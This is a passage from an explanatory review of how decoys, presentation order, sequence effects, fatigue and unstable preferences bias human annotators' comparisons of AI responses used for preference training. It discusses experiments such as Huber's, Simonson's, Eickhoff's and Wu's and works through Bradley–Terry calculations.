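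One explanation is that people judge a value relative to the range of values they see. With only the two original beers, the competitor's 20-point advantage in quality covers the whole range. A decoy rated 40 widens the range to 30 points, so the same advantage covers only two-thirds of it. Similarly, a decoy ankle answer that is 60% correct would make A's accuracy lead over B look smaller.

To test this, Huber and colleagues varied where they put the decoy. Decoys that stretched the range on the target's weaker attribute raised its share by 13 points. But a decoy rated 30, which stretched the range further, did no better than one rated 40, so range can't be the full explanation. Another kind of decoy was priced between the two beers, at $2.20, which might draw attention to price and make the cheap beer's saving seem larger. It raised the target's share by only 4 points, which was not statistically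 significant.

*Context Effects without Context* (2005) describes a related effect called trade-off contrast, in which how good an option looks depends on the other trade-offs in the set. A is 180 words longer than B and 20 percentage points more accurate, which is 9 extra words per point. If other answers in the query require 30 extra words per point, A looks good by comparison.

Annotators may also compare the items in pairs and count wins. B always beats the decoy and beats A half the time, so it averages 1.5 wins. If A also beats the decoy half the time, it averages only one. An annotator in a hurry can start with the easy comparison, find that B clearly beats the decoy, and choose B without making the other comparisons.

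### Choosing what is easy to defend

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure of their preferences choose the option they can best justify. Someone who can't decide whether accuracy matters more than brevity can justify choosing B over the other options because it is both shorter and more accurate than the dominated decoy. Similarly, they can justify choosing a middle option because it offers some of each.

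Simonson tested this on 372 students in marketing courses. He told some that their choices would stay confidential. He told the others to put their names on the questionnaire, and that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification. In one task, 31% of students chose a cheaper beer over a better one when they had no third option. The share was 43% when the cheaper beer dominated a decoy, and 19% when the better beer did.

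Changing which beer dominated the decoy moved the cheap beer's share by 16 percentage points among students whose answers were confidential and by 33 points among those who might have to explain their choices. Across the beers and cars in the experiment, this effect was 17 points larger on average when students expected to justify their choices.

Simonson studied the compromise effect and found that an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle of the set. In one variant, he described three calculator batteries but said that one was unavailable. The share of people choosing a battery with a 12-hour life and a 2% chance of corrosion rose from 40% to 66% when the unavailable battery made it the middle option. Since nobody could choose the unavailable battery, the change must have come from how people compared the other two. By analogy, a reference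 answer that is on the screen but not among the candidates might shift an annotator's choice.

Expecting to justify the choice hardly changed the compromise effect in this experiment, although an earlier pilot with 147 students had found that it did. The evidence that the search for reasons drives these effects is therefore stronger for decoys than for compromises. Justification matters in annotation because companies check annotators' work, and some projects, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, ask for written explanations. Writing an explanation may make annotators more careful, but Simonson's results suggest that it could also push them towards the answer that is easiest to defend.

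### Does the set change which features people notice?

In 1977, Tversky offered an account of how people judge similarity. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treats each object as a collection of features. The similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = w1 × f(features they share) − w2 × f(features only a has) − w3 × f(features only b has)

where f measures how prominent the features are and the w's are weights. He argued that prominence depends on the set. A feature that every item shares does not help to sort them, so people pay less attention to it, and they pay more to features that divide the set into groups. He called this the diagnosticity principle. In a query where all the answers are accurate, it suggests that annotators would look at tone or length instead.

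In one of Tversky's tests, people chose which country was most similar to Austria. Given Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. He argued that Poland made people think about political systems, which at the time linked Austria with Sweden, while Norway made them think about geography.

Vote-splitting could produce much of the same pattern. Norway takes votes from Sweden because the two are alike, and without Poland in the list, its 15% of votes can go to Hungary. That would raise Hungary from 36% to 51% with no change in what people noticed. Tversky's explanation would then be needed only for the remaining nine points of Hungary's rise to 60%.

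Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the test and found an average effect of 4.75%. After they ruled out vote-splitting, the effect was 0.41%, too small to distinguish from zero. *Features of similarity*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The other items shown may still change what people attend to in other tasks, but this well-known demonstration is weak evidence that they do. Vote-splitting is a less obvious explanation for Chen and Vinayak's results, because their workers sorted a whole set rather than picking one match.

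### A pair has context too

Showing only two answers at a time avoids decoys and compromises, but each answer is still context for the other. The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied this by comparing joint evaluation, where people see two options side by side, with separate evaluation, where they see only one.

In a 1996 experiment, Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. Those who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so those who saw only one relied on the cover. Seeing both made the number of entries easy to judge.

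The same can happen with AI answers. A reader can easily tell whether an answer is rude or badly formatted, but may struggle to judge a list of six safety precautions until another answer lists nine. The comparison can help. If two answers give different doses of a medicine, for example, the annotator learns that at least one needs checking. But it can also make a trivial difference seem important, such as having nine bullet points rather than six. Most chatbot users read one answer at a time, so an attribute that decides the comparison may matter little to them.

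This can also violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, even when each query shows only two items. The model requires consistency across pairs. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, A must beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. Suppose three answers have 100, 150 and 200 words and are 60%, 70% and 80% accurate. An annotator might overlook a 50-word difference and choose the more accurate answer in each neighbouring pair, but when comparing the shortest and longest answers, notice that one is twice as long and choose the shorter. These three choices form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

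People's preferences between AI responses can differ depending on whether they rate each response separately or compare them in pairs. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people judge the same responses both ways, using a seven-point scale for the ratings. The preferences implied by the ratings differed from the pairwise choices about 60% of the time. In one example, annotators rated the more detailed answer higher but chose the more accurate one in the pair.

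Ratings and comparisons can disagree without anyone reversing a preference. Two answers can get the same rating on a seven-point scale, yet an annotator comparing them may prefer one. Random error also causes mismatches. The 60% figure comes from the answers of a 2023 model much weaker than current ones, so it is better evidence that the two formats can disagree than of how often they do now.

### Decoys among documents

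The attraction effect has been easiest to study with products, but Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, looked for it in a task much closer to annotation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a search topic and ranked three documents by relevance. The documents were web pages, news stories and medical articles whose relevance experts had already judged.

For each topic, Eickhoff chose a relevant document A and an irrelevant document B. In the decoy condition, the third document was worded similarly to B but scored lower on a standard keyword-matching formula. In the control condition, the third document was irrelevant and unlike A or B. There were 50 such sets from each of the three collections, and the order on the screen was random.

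Workers ranked the irrelevant document B as most relevant 35% of the time with the decoy, compared with 12% in the control condition. A was still the most common first choice in both conditions. The increase for B is more striking because the similarity effect should have reduced its share, with the similar decoy taking some of its first-place rankings.

The decoy may not fully explain the result. Readers might not find the third document worse than B just because its keyword score is lower. Workers could also have noticed that two of the three documents were about the same thing and concluded that this was what the topic meant. That would still be a contextual bias, but not one caused by dominance.

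In a larger test, Eickhoff collected judgements on 4,500 topic-document pairs, with three workers per pair. Labels from the decoy rankings matched expert labels 71% of the time, compared with 79% for labels from a plain task that showed one document at a time. The difference was statistically significant in five of the nine topic groups. Part of it may come from the ranking format, since Eickhoff counted only the top-ranked document as relevant. On a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, a search model trained on the decoy labels for web pages scored 0.23, and the same model trained on the plain labels scored 0.28.

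Text shown alongside the items also changed judgements. Eickhoff added three uninformative fields to each document, including a made-up "k-Index". Workers judged 59% of documents relevant when the fields were complete, but only 44% when the values were "unknown". In another test, workers saw earlier workers' real votes, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 76% because they followed early mistakes. In a third test, workers had to judge each document from the uninformative fields before they could read it. Too few changed their minds after reading, and their final accuracy was 67%, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. An annotation screen that shows a model's name, an automatic score or a colleague's verdict could cause similar problems.

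Nuo Chen, Jiqun Liu and colleagues (2023) later found a pattern similar to the decoy experiment's in two public datasets of people using search engines. Users were more likely to click on a document, and rated it as more useful, when the results page also contained a similar but inferior one. The data came from ordinary searches rather than a controlled experiment, so pages with decoys may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

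Few projects check for such effects. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies from three years of a leading crowdsourcing conference. It found that cognitive biases could have affected the vast majority of the studies, but that researchers rarely assessed or reported these biases. The paper's checklist of biases to consider before collecting data includes the decoy effect.

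### The dispute over whether decoys work outside tables of numbers

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that the attraction effect depends on the artificial way researchers describe the options. They could produce it when every attribute was a number, such as a toaster oven's durability score of 7.2. It typically disappeared when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or when a photograph rather than a number showed the quality of a hotel room. Yang and Lynn (2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the effect with various products and descriptions, and only 11 gave a reliable result.

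The original researchers, Huber, Payne and Puto, replied in the same year that the effect should be expected only when people notice that one option dominates another and have no strong preference to begin with. They argued that many of the failed attempts did not meet these conditions. Simonson added that the effect had always mattered mainly as a test of theories of choice, which it could still serve as even if it did not appear in realistic settings. They all defended the effect as a fact about human choice, but accepted that it needs particular conditions. Huber and colleagues had already expected in their 1982 paper that it would weaken with more options or attributes, because dominance would be harder to spot.

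Context effects can also occur when the options are not described with numbers. Trueblood and colleagues (2013) asked people to pick the largest of three rectangles, which differed in height and width, and found all three effects. Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling (2018) showed that the arrangement of the shapes mattered. In some layouts, the decoy made people less likely to choose the shape that dominated it. A developer therefore cannot assume that a decoy will always make people more likely to choose the better of two similar answers.

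This evidence is mixed on whether decoys affect judgements of long AI answers. Answers don't come with accuracy labels, so an annotator who misses the decoy's errors will not see that it is dominated. An annotator's taste can also be strong enough to settle the choice before the decoy has any effect. However, Eickhoff's workers read ordinary prose, and the measured shift was large. Answers sampled from one model may also include two with the same structure, one of which has an extra mistake, and this makes dominance easy to see.

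No well-known study has measured how human rankings of AI responses change when a decoy, an extreme answer or a near-twin is added to the set. Researchers have tested language models for decoy effects, but a model's choices are not evidence of how people would rank the same answers. The size of the three effects in preference data is therefore unknown, and the figures of 9 points for consumer products and 23 for documents would be poor guides to it.

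Annotators' instructions could affect how much the other answers shown change a comparison. Asking annotators to score each answer before comparing them, as in the project on search answers, encourages them to look at each one carefully. But it also turns several pages of prose into a small table of numbers, the format in which researchers have found the attraction effect most reliably.

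## How does presentation order change a comparison?

Two annotators can choose differently between the same answers because they read them in a different order. The choice can depend on which answer is on the left (a position effect) and on whether the query comes early or late in the session (a sequence effect). Swapping the left and right answers in half the queries helps with the position effect but doesn't remove the influence of earlier queries.

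### Why the first or last answer might have an advantage

Psychologists call an advantage for the first item primacy and an advantage for the last item recency. In their checklist for crowdsourcing, Draws and colleagues treat both as forms of anchoring, which means relying too heavily on one reference point. When an annotator compares two AI answers, the first is a natural anchor. The annotator looks for its facts and structure in the second, so a correct answer organised differently may seem incomplete. Recency can arise because an annotator who has read two 300-word answers remembers the second one better.

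Survey researchers have found that people sometimes favour the early options in a list and sometimes the late ones. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) argued that people who read a list tend to favour the early options, because they think hardest about those and may stop at the first acceptable one. People who hear a list tend to favour the late options, which they still remember. Election results fit the pattern for reading. Miller and Krosnick (1998) found that candidates in Ohio, where the order of names varies between precincts, gained about 2.5 percentage points on average from being listed first.

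Annotators read their options, which suggests they will favour the first (primacy), but long answers strain memory, which suggests they will favour the last (recency). A developer therefore can't predict from theory which position will have the advantage.

### What human preference data shows

The annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference preferred the second answer more often than the first. Wang and colleagues report that Response 2 won 41.6% of the comparisons and Response 1 won 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. In the rest, the annotators' grades averaged to zero. Most of the difference came from slight preferences, since Response 2 was "slightly better" in 18.5% of comparisons and Response 1 in 14.8%.

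Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Annotators may have had a recency bias, so the answer they read later made a stronger impression. Or stronger models may have written more of the second answers, in which case the annotators were right to prefer them.

The same annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing the two. Response 2 had the higher rating in 39.3% of cases and Response 1 in 33.9%, almost the same difference as in the comparisons. We would expect this if the second answers really were better. But the annotators could see both answers when they rated them, so recency bias could have affected the ratings too. A record of which model wrote each answer would help to separate these explanations, and showing the same pairs in both orders would settle the question.

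Votes from the public show less position bias. In 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind the voting site Chatbot Arena, released about 57,000 votes for a prediction contest. The site randomly assigns the two models to the left and right, so model quality should not favour either side. The left-hand answer won about 35% of the votes, the right-hand answer won about 34%, and the rest were ties. Position figures for the human preference datasets of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, although developers could count how often each side won from the stored labels alone.

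### Showing the same pair both ways

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) mainly studied AI judges, but they also tested the effect of order on 75 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. For each of 25 instructions, the researchers drew 15 pairs of AI answers and showed each pair in both orders. Three workers judged each set of 30 comparisons. The workers had to click to open system A's answer and then click again to open system B's, so the researchers also controlled which answer they read first.

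The researchers counted how often a worker chose the same position both times, and so picked a different answer after the swap. For the position where this happened more often, the average was 20% of pairs. Choosing by coin toss would produce 25% for each position.

A figure below 25% doesn't show whether the workers had a position bias. Coin tosses would give 25%, but unbiased workers who mostly know what they prefer should score well below that, so a lower figure could still include some bias. Ordinary inconsistency could also produce the whole result. A worker with no position bias who picks the answer they prefer 72% of the time, and the other by mistake the rest of the time, would choose the first position twice in 0.72 × 0.28 = 20% of pairs.

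The two positions need to be compared with each other. Suppose A is better than B by some gap, and annotators add a fixed bias to whichever answer comes second. The odds of choosing the second position are exp(bias + gap) when A is there and exp(bias − gap) when B is there. Multiplying these cancels the gap, so if the two choices are independent,

share choosing second both times / share choosing first both times = exp(2 × bias)

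The bias is zero if the shares are 20% and 20%, and 0.35 towards the second position if they are 20% and 10%. This calculation works for any mixture of easy and difficult pairs, as long as the bias is the same for all of them. Koo and colleagues gave only the larger share for people, so their figures don't determine the size of the bias. Their workers also judged both versions of a pair in one sitting, so anyone who remembered their earlier choice would look more consistent than they were.

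### What balancing the order can and cannot do

Counterbalancing means showing items equally often in each position, so that position is not tied to any item or source. It stops a position bias from favouring one source, but it doesn't restore the answers people would have given without the bias.

Suppose answer A's true advantage over answer B is 1 on the log-odds scale, the scale of score differences in the Bradley–Terry model when β = 1. Annotators also favour whichever answer comes second by 0.5. When A comes first, its advantage falls to 0.5 and it wins 62.2% of the time. When A comes second, its advantage rises to 1.5 and it wins 81.8% of the time. If the developer shows each order equally often, A wins 72.0% of comparisons, and the model recovers an advantage of ln(0.720/0.280), or about 0.94, instead of 1.

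The recovered gap is too small because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the win rate approaches 100%. Without bias, A would win 73.1% of the time. Showing A second raises its win rate by only 8.7 percentage points, while showing it first lowers the rate by 10.9. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of bias, starting with 0.13, which is roughly what the HelpSteer2-Preference split would imply if recency caused all of it.

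| Bias towards second place | A wins when first | A wins when second | Gap recovered with balanced order | Gap recovered if A is always second | Gap recovered if A is always first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 70% | 76% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 0.945 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 27% | 95% | 0.45 | 3 | −1 |

With balanced order, a moderate bias does little damage. At a bias of 0.5, the recovered gap is 94% to 96% of the true gap for any true gap up to 3. Shrinking every gap by almost the same proportion has nearly the same effect as slightly lowering β. A stays ahead of B even in the last row.

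Position bias does more harm when an answer's position depends on which model wrote it. For example, a script might always put the new model's answer first and the old model's second. If the new model is truly better by 0.3 and annotators have a bias of 0.5 towards the second answer, the new model wins only 45% of comparisons, and the developer concludes that it is worse. With balanced order, it would win 57%, and the developer would estimate its advantage at 0.28.

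Even a partial imbalance in presentation order can make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose one of them appears second in 60% of queries. With a bias of 0.5 toward the second response, that model wins 52.4% of the time. Over 10,000 comparisons, that lead is far larger than random error would explain.

Counterbalancing also does not correct individual labels. Annotators usually see a pair in only one order, and A loses 38% of the comparisons where it comes first, so a developer can't tell from a single pair whether position decided the label.

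An even split between left and right doesn't rule out position effects, because annotators may have opposite biases. If half of them add 0.5 to the first answer and the other half add 0.5 to the second, each side wins equally often, but the gap still shrinks to 0.945. The Chatbot Arena votes are therefore good evidence against a strong bias that most voters share, but they provide little evidence about individual biases, which take repeated judgements from the same person to detect.

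### The influence of the previous item

Sequence effects can push a judgement away from the previous one or towards it. In a contrast effect, an item looks worse after a good one and better after a bad one. In assimilation, the annotator uses the last score as an anchor and doesn't move far enough from it. Because of the gambler's fallacy, an annotator who has just given the same label three times may also feel that the other one is due, even when the items come in random order.

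Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these patterns in existing language datasets. They fitted the equation

score = a + r × previous score + c × expert score + random error

with a logistic version for yes-or-no labels. If the annotator judges each item on its merits, the expert score explains the answer and r is zero. A positive r means that the previous score pulls the next one towards it, and a negative r means that it pushes the next one away.

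In two yes-or-no tasks, r was negative. In the first, workers judged which of two events in a text happened first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, r was −0.567. For an item that could go either way, this means a worker would give a label about 43% of the time right after using it, and 57% of the time after using the other label. In the second task, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. The effect was smaller, with r at −0.169, or about 48% against 52%.

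Mathur and colleagues say that contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain the negative values. The gambler's fallacy seems more plausible for the event task, because the order of two events has no quality that could make the next pair look better or worse.

Ratings of machine translations showed the opposite effect, with a higher score for one translation raising the score for the next. Workers used a 100-point slider to judge how well each translation captured the meaning of a reference. They rated translations in sets of 100, with at least 15 workers per set. The researchers put each worker's scores on a common scale and used the reliable workers' average in place of an expert score. When the previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next rose by only 0.03 standard deviations for reliable workers (r = 0.030), compared with 0.19 for workers who had failed the quality checks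 (r = 0.192).

A simpler comparison gave a larger effect. Translations that followed a high-scoring one received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. This comparison doesn't adjust for the quality of the later translations, so the regression better estimates the effect of the previous item.

Averaging over 15 workers reduced the difference only from 0.18 to 0.12, because everyone working on a set saw the translations in the same order. If each worker had seen a different random order, the influence of the previous item would have mostly averaged out. Mathur and colleagues note that comparisons between whole translation systems were fairly safe, since each system's output appeared after both good and bad translations, but they considered the scores of individual translations unreliable for training automatic metrics. The same concern applies to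 reward models, which also learn from judgements of individual outputs.

When workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive they were overall, r was close to zero among reliable workers. Six other ratings came between one rating of anger and the next, which may have weakened the influence of the earlier score. The dataset was also small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

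### Standards that shift with the material

The first items in a session can also set an annotator's standards. *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) tested this with people judging the relevance of documents to a search topic. One group started with highly relevant documents, another with moderately relevant ones and a third with irrelevant ones. All the groups then judged the same mixed set. Those who had started with irrelevant documents gave the mixed set significantly higher scores on average than the other groups did.

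*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), which tests language models for the same effect, describes the earlier documents as setting a threshold, so that people need less to be satisfied after a run of poor ones. This is a contrast effect, whereas the translation scores showed assimilation. The difference may come from how many items set the standard, since Scholer's participants had judged a series of similar documents and Mathur's regression included only one previous item.

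Pairwise comparisons should be less vulnerable to shifting standards than ratings are. If a run of poor answers makes the next two answers each look 0.2 points better, the difference between them stays the same, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only that difference. But many projects also ask annotators how much better the winner is, or let them reject both answers, and those judgements depend on a standard. A bad answer might also affect how the annotator judges the next answer more than the one after it, which would favour one position.

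Expecting the better answer to alternate between sides could directly affect comparisons. An annotator who has chosen the left answer four times in a row may start to feel that the right one is due. The choice of side would then depend on earlier queries, even if the annotator chose each side equally often overall. If answers are assigned to sides at random, this adds noise without favouring either source.

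### Several judgements on one screen

Some tasks show several items together and ask for a separate label for each. The other items provide context for each label, as they do in a ranking, but the annotator also labels the items one after another, so a contextual bias is hard to tell apart from a sequence effect.

In *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning*, Zhuang and Young (2015) studied how the other items in a batch affect the judgement of each one. Crowdworkers marked inappropriate LinkedIn comments, such as spam or abuse, in batches of up to five. In one example, a comment linking to a YouTube video appeared in two batches. Workers accepted it when the other four comments also contained links, but marked it as inappropriate when it was the only one with a link.

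In a controlled test, the researchers used comments that nine trained LinkedIn employees had already labelled. They placed each comment in two batches, alongside different comments, and gave the batches to different workers. Workers were significantly less likely to catch an inappropriate comment when the batch contained at least one other inappropriate comment. They were also significantly more likely to flag an acceptable comment by mistake when it appeared with several inappropriate ones. However, workers flagged fewer acceptable comments by mistake when they saw a comment with others than when they saw it alone, perhaps because the other comments reminded them of the rules.

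Zhuang and Young then fitted a statistical model to 6,121 annotations of 1,000 five-comment batches, and found that workers tended to mark either all five comments as inappropriate or none. They suggest that a worker who has seen four similar comments may label the fifth without reading it carefully, and that workers expect inappropriate comments to be rare and so hesitate to mark many. The second idea can explain why workers miss inappropriate comments but not why they would mark a whole batch, so more than one habit is probably involved.

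In a follow-up, *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches*, Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues (2015) describe how such expectations could work. They assume that a worker sometimes judges each item on its own and sometimes ranks the batch and labels a certain number of the top items positive. When ranking, a worker who expects two good film reviews in every batch of five will label a lukewarm review positive beside four hostile ones, but negative beside four enthusiastic ones. In the researchers' example, the review title "Average In The Extreme" looks much more positive beside "Stack of Lies". A developer who has AI answers labelled as acceptable or unacceptable in batches could run into the same problem, since most annotators will have some idea of how many failures to expect.

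### Warming up and getting tired

Annotators change over a session even if no particular item influences them. They learn the task, settle on a way of using the scale, and eventually get tired or bored.

Among reliable workers in Mathur's translation data, the influence of the previous score fell from 0.044 in the first third of the 100 translations to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last, which suggests that they were learning. Workers who had failed the quality checks showed no such decline. Early judgements in a session may therefore be the most vulnerable to sequence effects, at least among people who are trying to do the job well.

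In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found a pattern that looks more like fatigue. They analysed 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets by 908 people in the United States, each of whom judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Tweets shown last were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to be labelled hate speech than those shown first, and about 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive language. The researchers had randomly assigned tweets to positions, so later tweets should not have been milder.

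The researchers suggest that tired or bored annotators looked less carefully and so found less to report. People may also have got used to the language and no longer found it offensive. The design cannot separate these explanations, because all 15 annotators of a tweet saw it at the same point in the session. Beck and colleagues also acknowledge that the random assignment might have failed.

The trend for hate speech is less certain than the reported significance test suggests. The published margins of error are about as wide as they would be if all 44,550 annotations were independent, but 15 people judging the same tweet tend to agree. If their labels have a correlation of 0.3, the true margins are about 2.3 times as wide. The hate speech trend could then easily be due to chance, while the trend for offensive language would probably still be significant.

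Fifty tweets is also a short session for a professional annotator, and comparing two long answers is more tiring than reading a tweet. Draws and colleagues warn that performance may get worse late in a task, especially if workers didn't know at the start how long it would be. A tired annotator in a yes-or-no task can save effort by answering "no". In a comparison, they might instead choose whichever answer looks longer, or keep clicking the same side. Clicking the same side would turn fatigue into a position effect. A developer could check for this by comparing how often each side wins early and late in a session, but only if the dataset records the order of both the answers and the queries.

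## Do annotators hold stable preferences that a better query could reveal?

Counterbalancing and similar corrections rest on the assumption that an annotator would have given a particular answer if the layout had no influence. On one view, this is correct because each annotator has a settled preference, which a better query would measure with less error. On the other view, annotators often form a preference while they answer, using whatever the query brings to mind. In those cases, the wording, instructions and interface partly create the preference, so there was no settled preference for a better query to reveal.

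The Bradley–Terry model assumes that annotators hold stable preferences, since its scores stay the same from one query to the next. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) notes that the standard methods for learning people's moral preferences also assume stability, often treating a preference as a weighted sum of features.

The view that people construct their preferences comes from psychology. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) studied pairs of gambles with nearly equal average payoffs, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 33% chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer gamble but set a higher price on the riskier one, probably because naming a price in dollars drew their attention to the size of the prize. Slovic (1995) argued from such results that people often have no existing ranking of the options and form one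 when asked.

### How often people repeat an answer

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their details shuffled. The results cover the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

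Participants gave their own more common answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. This measure can't fall below 50%, because the more common of two answers always makes up at least half of the total. The published averages and spread imply that two answers from the same person on a controversial pair would match about 80% of the time.

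People were less consistent about AI responses in the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Their two judgements matched in 68% of comparisons overall. The rate was 74% for the 46 pairs where they had first called one response much better, and 59% for the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. The scale also included "about the same", so some mismatches may come from people who moved to a tie rather than switching sides.

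Clearer tasks can give more consistent answers. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) had one person label the topics of news articles twice. Agreement between the two rounds was about 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Participants in the kidney study don't seem to have changed their answers out of haste. On each controversial pair, they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to details such as years of life gained, and used those weights to score the patients. People answered more consistently when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.54). This correlation may be partly circular, since the repeated answers helped to determine the weights.

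Under both views, we would expect judgements on close calls to be unstable. If preferences are settled, a small random error can reverse a narrow preference. If people construct them, a passing thought has the most influence when neither option is clearly better.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models from two sessions by the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. The figure was 89% for an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule without error. The researchers suggest that real participants may have changed how they decided, but a person who kept to one rule and made occasional random mistakes would also score below 89%.

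Some evidence is consistent with annotators holding stable preferences that differ from person to person. In a case study of human labelling, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that stable individual tendencies explained disagreement better than random noise did. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two AI responses were, then showed them some pairs again in reverse order. Their second rating was never more than one point away from the first on a five-point scale. Yet different people agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, scoring 0.33 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging similarity isn't the same as having a preference, but this shows that annotators can disagree with each other even when each is consistent.

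### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They describe four categories of answer and apply them to PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people scored language models' replies on a scale up to 100. They find 44 cases in which the same person gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart.

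| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | One person's scores for the same reply | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference, but the task requires an answer | 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting in reply to "Hello" | 57% |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | A failure of the task or of attention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 9% |
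| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may not be firm yet | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 2% |

These percentages describe only the answers that changed, so they don't mean that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on how the researchers read the content. They report that all the inconsistent scores for generic content were non-attitudes, but they define a non-attitude partly as a response to content that gives no basis for a preference.

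The repeated queries may not have been identical either. In the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, people could see replies from up to four models, so the same greeting might have looked better beside a clumsy reply than beside a warmer one. Some of the changes could therefore be due to contextual bias.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, again out of 100. They chose three pairs of prompts that meant much the same thing but used different words. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

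A simpler explanation is that the annotators weren't paying attention. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. But someone can pass a check without reading every prompt carefully, and a change in rating from 100 to 0 on a request for reactor sabotage could easily be a slip.

Removing inconsistent annotators can change the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent people changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent, while someone who tries to distinguish between moderately harmful prompts has more room to vary.

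Ghafouri and colleagues also discuss a defence of the usual approach. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the 75% may measure a real but weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. The Bradley–Terry model would turn it into a score difference of about 1.1 (ln 3, with β = 1). The researchers accept this defence when the annotator weighs legitimate considerations slightly differently each time. But they worry that the model doesn't separate such cases from non-attitudes or from answers that depend on wording or order.

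For example, an annotator who always chooses A when it is on the left, and tosses a coin when it is on the right, also picks A 75% of the time if the order is balanced. So does a group in which half the people always choose A and half have no preference. The fitted difference is 1.1 in every case, but it describes what each person wants well only when each person has a weak preference. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to ask the same people repeatedly in different layouts.

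### What a missed swap shows

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs, handed them the one they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of short AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, this was the response the participant had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

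Wu concludes that annotators' preferences depend on how researchers ask for them. But a person with a stable preference could also miss a swap. The page showed neither the other response nor a label such as A or B, so participants had to recognise one of two unfamiliar texts from memory. They may not have reread it, since they had just compared the pair and could explain their choice without looking.

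The written justifications help distinguish between these explanations. Language models classified them without knowing which swaps participants had detected, and people checked the classifications. In 69 of the 182 missed swaps (38%), the justification described the response the participant had originally chosen. These participants seem to have remembered what they liked and either overlooked the swap or decided not to mention it, which is evidence that their preferences were stable for at least a few seconds.

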